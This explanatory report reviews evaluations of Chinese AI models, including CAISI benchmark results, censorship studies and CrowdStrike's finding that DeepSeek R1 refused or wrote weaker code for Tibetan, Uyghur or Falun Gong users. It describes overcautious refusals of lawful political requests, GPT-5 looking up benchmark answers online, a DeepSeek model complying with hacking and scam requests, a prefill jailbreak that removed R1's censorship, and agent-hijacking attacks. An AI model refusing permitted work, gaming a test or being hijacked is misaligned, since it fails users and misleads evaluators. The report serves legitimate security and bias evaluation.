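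| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

It is fair to call DeepSeek V3.1 "far behind" in hacking, since the best American model solved about 80% more tasks on both benchmarks. A small part of GPT-5's lead on Cybench may not be genuine, because NIST later found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task by looking up the answer online. Cybench has 40 tasks, so those three would account for at most 7.5 percentage points of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead.

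V3.1 scored about one point below the best American model on general knowledge. It beat Opus 4 clearly in mathematics and narrowly in science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only downloadable American model in the evaluation, on every benchmark in the table except the two for hacking, though gpt-oss is much smaller and so cheaper to run. In September 2025, a company that needed to keep its data on its own machines couldn't use GPT-5 or Opus 4, and V3.1 was usually the strongest model CAISI tested that it could use.

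The term "foreign AI" covers far more than CAISI tested. All three foreign models came from DeepSeek, and the evaluation included none from France's Mistral or even China's Alibaba. The hijacking and jailbreak results are good evidence that DeepSeek had neglected security, but the company's nationality doesn't explain them. In Cisco's earlier test, 96% of the attacks succeeded against Llama, an American model.

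Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, went further than Lutnick, telling Axios that Chinese models were "like Huawei on steroids". Washington feared that Huawei, a Chinese company, would build the equipment that carries other countries' phone calls and data. Model weights on an American server send no data back to China, so the comparison works better for dependence. A country whose software companies all build on Qwen or DeepSeek would find it costly to switch.

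### Eric Hartford's objections

The angriest reply was *The Demonization of DeepSeek* by Eric Hartford, who makes AI models. He calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford openly states his own interest in the matter. He is known for Dolphin, a family of "uncensored" models made to refuse as little as possible, so he was unlikely to see too few refusals as a serious fault. Some of his objections are much stronger than others.

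Hartford accuses CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and downloaded weights, which don't. He is right about the difference and right that CAISI reported no spyware or data theft. But CAISI's security findings come from the weights, so they apply to downloaded copies too. Hartford suggests that readers run the model and watch their network traffic. This would show whether the software sends data out, but not whether the model is vulnerable to hijacking or has a backdoor that makes it write bad code.

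Hartford also says CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, and asks where Llama, Mistral and Falcon were. His claim is wrong as stated, because CAISI tested gpt-oss, which is an open model. Hartford himself calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though he gives no figures.

A narrower version of the complaint is stronger. CAISI's release should have named the reference models used in its jailbreak tests. If gpt-oss was one of them, and Ticong's upper figure of 12% covers them all, then an American open-weight model resisted jailbreaks that worked on DeepSeek's. That would refute Hartford's argument that open models have fewer layers of protection. If CAISI compared R1-0528 only with GPT-5 and Opus 4, he could still be right, because the gap could be between open and closed models. Cisco's result for Llama supports his argument.

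Hartford also wanted the evaluation to include older American models, such as GPT-3 from 2020. That would have helped readers understand DeepSeek, though it would have been useless to buyers, since nobody choosing a model in late 2025 was considering GPT-3. One academic comparison, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025), found that attackers hijacked DeepSeek-V3 less often than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. So DeepSeek's models may not have been unusually weak for their generation. OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently improved their defences a great deal in a year, and DeepSeek hadn't kept up.

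He attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek spending less money on safety training, which explains the results but doesn't dispute them. His explanation is probably correct, and it is consistent with what DeepSeek has published about R1's short safety training.

Hartford objects to private benchmarks, calling tests that nobody can reproduce "advocacy research". Developers can't train on private tests, but outsiders can't check them, which is a real drawback when the tester belongs to a government with a stake in the outcome. Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA are public, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun them on V3.1. The hijacking result most needs an independent repeat, because it is the most alarming number in the evaluation and DeepSeek has published nothing comparable.

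His complaint about cost is mistaken. He says CAISI claimed, without giving a method, that DeepSeek's models cost more per token (a word or part of a word). CAISI instead compared the cost of reaching similar results, and Daily Security Review reports that CAISI explained its choice of models and admitted the limits of the comparison.

Hartford thinks CAISI's purpose was to protect American companies from a free competitor, and this argument is stronger than most of his technical points. The White House ordered the evaluation in a plan for American dominance. Lutnick's department is responsible for promoting American industry, and he used the results to tell people not to buy foreign products. NIST lists among CAISI's duties guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An evaluator with these duties will tend to ask questions whose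 answers favour American companies, and whether DeepSeek costs more than GPT-5-mini is an odd question for a security agency.

The motive behind the evaluation seems to have influenced the choice of tests and the press release but left the measurements largely sound. DeepSeek's own data support the jailbreak finding. CAISI has since published results that help Chinese developers, including V4's lower costs and, in its summary of GLM-5.2, the finding that the model may resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It would have had no reason to mention either result if it only wanted to discredit Chinese models.

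CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Hartford also objects that CAISI looked for Chinese bias in the models but never for American bias.

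## Tests for political censorship and Chinese state narratives

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China.

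A model can satisfy these rules by refusing to answer, by leaving out facts or by repeating the official line. Refusals are the easiest to count. Evaluators can notice an omission only if they know what the answer should have contained. In Pan and Xu's tests, for example, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This false answer could be the result of censorship or an ordinary AI mistake.

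A test of DeepSeek's app measures the app's filter and the model together, so an evaluator who wants to know what DeepSeek trained into the weights has to run the model outside the app. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that R1 still censors its answers when people run it privately.

### What R1 wouldn't discuss

Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, ran the best-known early test. For *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster wrote starter questions on subjects such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, then automatically generated more from them, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic. R1 refused 1,156 of them, or about 85%.

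Many of these refusals were patriotic speeches. Asked about broadcasting pro-independence messages in Taipei, R1 replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that all Chinese people would resolutely oppose any attempt to divide the country. R1 also skipped its usual written reasoning before such answers, so Webster's software could count them by checking for missing reasoning. Webster called the censorship "crude, blunt-force" and guessed that DeepSeek had done the minimum needed to satisfy the authorities. Users could often get around the censorship by asking about another country or requesting fiction.

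The 85% figure makes R1 look more unusual than it was. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of Promptfoo's 1,156 prompts. Many of the prompts were requests for help with something most developers would consider harmful, whichever country it concerned. Webster had promised a follow-up on prompts "censored by ChatGPT", and he could have used the more than 900 that o3-mini-high refused.

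Naseh and colleagues therefore built a cleaner set of questions. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Because they kept only censored questions, R1's 100% rate on the set doesn't show how often it censors these topics. But they also generated 30 new questions on each of 96 topics. R1 censored every question on 66 topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

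On the larger set, 97% of R1's censored answers contained a stock positive statement about China and fewer than 3% were plain refusals, so an evaluator who searched only for refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship.

The same questions produced very different results in other languages and other DeepSeek models.

| Model and language | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
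| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81% |
| R1, Farsi | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13% |
| Six distilled R1 models, English | 0.15–0.30% |

The test questions were chosen because R1 failed them, so V3's rate would probably be closer to R1's on other questions. Still, the two models share a base, so most of R1's censorship probably came from its later training. The distilled models picked up almost none of this censorship.

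The censorship was also easy to remove. Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them if necessary, and got full answers to 98% of the questions. The search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and its version censored none of the 10,030 questions. But its answers weren't more truthful than the jailbroken R1's. When GPT-4.1 compared the two sets for accuracy, it preferred the jailbroken R1's answers 58% of the time. In one case, it faulted Perplexity's version for wrongly calling the activist Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

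A researcher at the Internet Governance Project, an American academic group, got R1 to criticise Beijing without technical tricks, in a conversation held in Korean on January 25, 2025. At first, R1 acknowledged Xi Jinping's authoritarian policies but said that the Chinese people supported him. The researcher then asked about Hong Kong, the odds of a successful invasion of Taiwan and the Communist Party's problems. By the end, R1 was describing forced labour and mass surveillance in Xinjiang and listing Xi's dictatorial actions.

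The researcher concluded that R1 was not the propaganda tool that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had described that same week. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, R1 responded with a statement about China's objectivity and fairness.

Both results are believable because NewsGuard recorded what R1 said when asked directly, while the Korean conversation led it towards criticism step by step. One of the last requests was to explain Xi's "dictatorial behavior", which assumes the answer, and chatbots often go along with a user's assumptions. The conversation is good evidence that R1 had learned the facts and that its censorship was shallow. But most people who want to know about Xinjiang won't ask ten questions to work up to it, so NewsGuard's result better reflects what they will read.

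### CAISI's "four times as many"

CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. According to Daily Security Review, it asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question. If a question had ten talking points and the answer agreed with one, the answer would score 10%.

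Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Ticong describes these figures as shares of responses, which doesn't quite match NIST's definition. By these scores, V3.1 agreed with about twice as many talking points as the American models in English and four to six times as many in Chinese.

CAISI's headline figure is that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading narratives as the American models. That figure includes models other than V3.1, and CAISI found R1-0528 to be the most censored Chinese model it had tested. If the American average was 2% to 3%, DeepSeek's models echoed 8% to 12% of the narratives, or roughly one in ten. The ratio is accurate, but readers who see only the ratio will probably imagine a model that recites propaganda most of the time.

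Small grading errors can also greatly change the ratio between such low rates. If the true rates were 9% and 1.5%, a sixfold gap, and the grader wrongly flagged one extra talking point in a hundred for every model, the measured rates would be 10% and 2.5%, a fourfold gap. The difference would still be 7.5 percentage points, so it is the safer figure to quote.

A model can have a low average score even if it completely censors a few subjects. One that repeated every talking point about Taiwan and none about anything else might score 5%. The score can also leave out refusals, because a model that declines to answer hasn't repeated any talking points. This is partly why CAISI's percentages are so far below Promptfoo's 85%. Promptfoo chose prompts likely to provoke censorship and counted whole answers, while CAISI counted individual talking points.

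In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with an expanded set of questions and talking points. The model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and it scored very low in Spanish and Arabic. NIST warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones, so they don't show how much more or less censored Kimi was than V3.1. On the new questions, R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI's 2026 reports on Chinese models don't cover censorship.

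Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

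The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't be the main explanation. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before China's rules took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but one early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause.

### Insecure code for Tibet and Falun Gong

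The tests described so far all use questions about politics. The security company CrowdStrike instead looked for political effects in ordinary programming work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), it ran the full R1 model from its weights, with no outside filter. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one line of background that said who the code was for, such as a bank based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. CrowdStrike ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of this line, for a total of 30,250 requests.

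R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes its reasoning flagged the group as sensitive, turned to the technical problem and included a detailed plan, but the final answer was still a refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". Its researchers had added no filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

The effect on security was smaller. When the prompt included no background line, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 16% for a Western open-weight model, according to Lawfare. The figure for R1 rose about eight percentage points, to 27.2%, when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this increase as "up to 50%".

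Each version of the background line produced 250 answers, so the 27.2% figure for Tibet represents 68 answers. If the background line made no difference, two samples of 250 would still differ by this much about 3% of the time. With 121 versions, one or two could look this bad by chance. The Tibet figure alone is therefore weak evidence. CrowdStrike's broader finding is stronger because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong each led to significantly less secure code, and three subjects so sensitive to Beijing would be unlikely to stand out by chance.

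An AI model graded the code, and its verdicts on whether code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Random grading errors would tend to make a real difference look smaller, but the grader could also have created a false difference if it graded code more harshly when shown who the code was for. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid the background line from the grader. It also doesn't report how much the Western models' code worsened with the same political terms, which would show whether the problem is specific to R1.

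CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write worse code when a prompt contains certain words, although the behavior resembles a backdoor. An eight-point increase would be ineffective sabotage because most of the code would still be sound, and the frequent refusals would make a target suspicious. CrowdStrike suggests that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unintended effects. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with something bad, and this association may have made its code worse.

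CrowdStrike found that a distilled R1 built on Llama often showed even stronger effects on code, yet the distilled models that Naseh and colleagues tested had almost no political censorship. These results are harder to explain if training in the party line caused the bad code. The distilled model might have inherited the associations without the stock answers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

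A side effect of training can still be a security risk. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 produced working sign-up forms and an administration panel but no real login checks, so anyone could have opened the panel and read the members' data. Its websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. Uyghur activists have good reason to fear Chinese hackers, and they are the users most likely to mention Uyghurs in a prompt. A company whose prompts never touch on such subjects faces little risk from this effect. Both should still check AI-written code, because about a fifth of R1's code was vulnerable even without political terms in the prompt.

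### Whether American models favour their own side

Hartford objected that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but never for American bias. CAISI asked American models the same questions, but all the questions were about China, in keeping with the White House's instruction to look for Communist Party talking points. A test for American bias would measure how often each country's models repeat misleading claims by the American government, such as those about Iraqi weapons in 2003. CAISI's scores show that DeepSeek's models favour Beijing more than American models do, but they don't show that American models are neutral.

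Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a mirror-image test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy (in Washington and Atlanta, for example) and an invented place. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

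| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

American models refused none of the requests set in American cities, which suggests that they do not protect their own government as Chinese models protect theirs. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the same petition was set in China.

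The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people. They refused 24% of requests to express support for the government, but 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of it. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also focused on organising, often tolerating criticism but removing posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, and refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government.

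The Chinese models censored their answers differently in Chinese and English. In Chinese, 23% of their answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

American models have a bias that protects Beijing, refusing 23% of the requests about China and almost none of the others. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, reported a similar pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It asked ten models from DeepSeek and five American companies to write material criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer ones.

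The Board ran its tests from Australia, where Chinese and Thai speech laws don't apply. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick included the explanation that criticising leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals.

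Some of the bias comes from training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov reports that Claude Opus answered more favourably in Chinese 88% of the time and GPT-4o 84% of the time; 50% would mean no difference. Waight and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

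Even a Chinese developer that never tried to censor its model would therefore end up with one that repeats some of Beijing's views, especially in Chinese. The same effect may also explain part of the 2% to 3% that American models scored on CAISI's test. It can't explain most of the censorship in Chinese models, because Pan and Xu found a much larger gap between Chinese and American models than between Chinese and English.

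*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) also supports Hartford. The researchers asked models from several regions to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and compared the moral judgements in the answers. The judgements differed by region, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values. The researchers conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview, and they doubt that governments or companies can make models "unbiased".

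The objection is right about a gap in CAISI's work but doesn't overturn CAISI's finding, which tests with no American government involvement also support. The two countries also differ in kind, because Chinese law requires every developer to suppress specified political content, while American users can switch between companies whose models lean in different directions.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of political bias

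American developers test their models for political bias, but mostly between America's left and right. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally thorough and well supported.

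| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model as the grader, but two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, and GPT-5 agreed with the grader on 92% of the even-handedness judgements it checked. Anthropic included no Chinese models and says it focused mainly on current American politics. Fortune noted that it published the test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", so Anthropic had a political reason to test how models treat the left and the right.

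OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tested only OpenAI's models. It used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Many of the topics came from American party platforms. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 (lower is better) for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side or refusing without good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the least neutral answers.

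A model could do very well on both tests and still refuse to help with a flyer about Xi, or repeat whatever Democrats and Republicans agree on, including false claims about foreign policy. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so other evaluators could give Kimi or DeepSeek the same test and add pairs that argue for and against Taiwan's independence.

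## Government tests of later Chinese models, December 2025 to July 2026

CAISI last published censorship scores for a Chinese model in December 2025. Its three reports since then leave out political answers and focus on the models' capabilities. Hacking is the only domain that all five of its reports on Chinese models cover.

| | DeepSeek (Sept 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
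|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent hijacking | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Biology safeguards | None named | No | No | Yes | No |
| Censorship | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cost | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adoption | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

CAISI doesn't seem to have published a test of any other Chinese model since July 2026. In late November, the news on the renamed agency's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISSI's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, is a draft about testing methods.

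The table shows only the results CAISI published, not everything it tested. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a first-hand account of CAISI testing R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI has since published much faster. Its GLM-5.2 report appeared a month after the model's release, and its Kimi K3 report appeared a week after that model's release.

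The same article claims CAISI has found that Chinese models move closer to the Communist Party's positions with every release. CAISI's published scores don't support this. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and CAISI has published no scores for later models.

None of the five reports mentions a test for backdoors, although NIST still lists checking for them among the agency's duties. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A backdoor would be one such difference.

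NIST's report on Kimi K2 Thinking was a shorter version of its 2025 DeepSeek report. It left out the security tests, so it does not show whether agents built on Kimi were as easy to hijack as those built on DeepSeek's models. NIST found Kimi only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. The two models solved the same share of Cybench's hacking puzzles (40%), but Kimi did better at exploiting software flaws in CVE-Bench, scoring 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7%. People downloaded Kimi only a tenth as often in its first month as they had DeepSeek R1.

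### How CAISI measures a lag in months

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported only on capability and cost. Its main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI based this figure on Item Response Theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. Two students' marks are hard to compare if one of them sat a harder exam, and the same is true of two models that took different benchmarks. The method gets around this by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. If model *i* has ability *θᵢ* and task *j* has difficulty *δⱼ*, the model's chance of solving the task is

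*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that together best explain the results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability.

It then converted the abilities to a points scale like the one for chess ratings. On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, and a lead of 400 points multiplies them by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro is 460 points:

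3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5, or 10^(460/400) ≈ 14.1

The two answers differ because "three" is rounded. Either way, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times V4 Pro's. As these examples show, that doesn't make it 13 times as likely to succeed.

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

CAISI converts the gap in points into months by plotting each country's record-setting models by release date and fitting a straight line to each set. The American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

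V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. American models gained about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points equal less than a month of progress. Random error therefore has little effect on the results, but the choice of benchmarks matters a lot.

### Two months behind or eight

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI says it committed to its set before seeing any results. Here are CAISI's scores, as percentages.

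| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
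| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and came within a point of it on the fifth. In those subjects, DeepSeek's claim of a two-month lag looks fair. But V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. DeepSeek's good scores on public tests may therefore partly reflect training on similar questions, though V4 Pro could also just be better at science than at long programming jobs.

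CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, so hacking and abstract reasoning each count for a fifth, although CAISI ran V4 Pro on only one test in each. Of the nine tests, the three with the large gaps would carry half the weight. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and estimated its 32% score from those. Someone who chose other domains, or weighted them by how people use the model, could reasonably get a shorter lag.

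The method also assumes that a weaker model is equally far behind on every kind of task. Across FrontierScience as a whole, GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were only about 1.3 times V4 Pro's. Averaging always shrinks such a ratio, because a benchmark includes tasks that are trivial or impossible for both models, but averaging alone is unlikely to shrink it from 13 to 1.3. V4 Pro is therefore much closer to GPT-5.5 in science than the overall score implies.

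Other estimates of the gap are shorter. Epoch AI puts the average at four months since January 2026, but it uses a different index and covers open-weight models from any country. UK AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Eight months is at the high end, but not extreme for a single Chinese model.

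V4 Pro did better on cost. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, as every other American model either did much worse on public tests or cost much more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but about a fifth as much for input that the model has already processed. This pricing favours agents, which resend much of the same text to the model at every step.

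### What GLM-5.2 refused

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished testing it on July 8 and published the results on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The report was CAISI's first since the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation to cover jailbreaks and hijacking, and its only one to include biology questions.

GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, but in hacking it matched Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. By contrast, hacking had been one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

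Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but when CAISI tested the model on PortBench, it scored 42%, well below even Opus 4.6. A bad set-up is unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI also used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, because GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it.

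To test whether GLM-5.2 would help with hacking, CAISI sent it 30 single-message requests for things such as attack plans, sabotage and ways around common defences. Each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because an attacker and a defender may otherwise ask the same technical question. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. By contrast, Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model CAISI had tested earlier complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including webcam hijacking and romance fraud.

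CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a version of V8 with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused to continue or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, but a model that refuses up to 31% of such tasks could plausibly refuse none of the ten.

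GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend on whether the user admits to a bad purpose, and a hacker need not mention one. But defenders also build exploits, to find out how urgently they need to fix a flaw, and a model that refused all such work would be much less useful to them. Attackers can get the same help from GLM-5.2, which is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

### Hijacking and biology

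All 31 public hijacking attacks failed against GLM-5.2. This was a big improvement on R1-0528, whose agents had followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as agents using American models. Neither open weights nor Chinese origin, then, makes a model easy to hijack. Because the attacks are public, Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to resist them specifically.

CAISI's second hijacking test, which used an automated system to generate new attacks, was a better but much narrower check on this. It covered one malicious task with one place to hide the instructions, and CAISI ran it five times. CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, which seems about right given the evidence.

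For biology, CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured detail by counting how many of the keywords it expected appeared in each answer. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed here too.

CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, and none of its public reports measures how much a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon. The closest tests in those reports are general science tests, which include some biology. Readers have to rely on Reflection AI's report for evidence of GLM-5.2's knowledge of pathogens. The model's biology score in that report was well above the median expert's.

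### Filters on one side of the comparison

CAISI used two versions of the leading American models in the GLM-5.2 report, one without the provider's filters and one with them.

| | American closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Trained-in refusals only | Trained-in refusals only |
| Hijacking and safeguard tests | Trained-in refusals and the provider's filters | Trained-in refusals only |

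The American filters included any classifiers for detecting dangerous biology or hacking. The safeguard results therefore reflect each product as users encounter it, rather than how well each developer trained its model to refuse. Some of the American models' lead on biology questions may come from the filters, but it isn't possible to tell how much from CAISI's report.

CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off. It could have separated the effect of training from that of filters by asking those versions the same biology questions, but it reports no such test. It could also have included an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which it had tested in 2025.

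### Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, before Moonshot's promised date for releasing the weights, the British and American governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Just Security, it was the first standalone assessment of a Chinese model that UK AISI had published.

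The assessment covers only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI say they ran few tests because of how K3 was hosted, but give no details. K3's overall hacking score is less certain than other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

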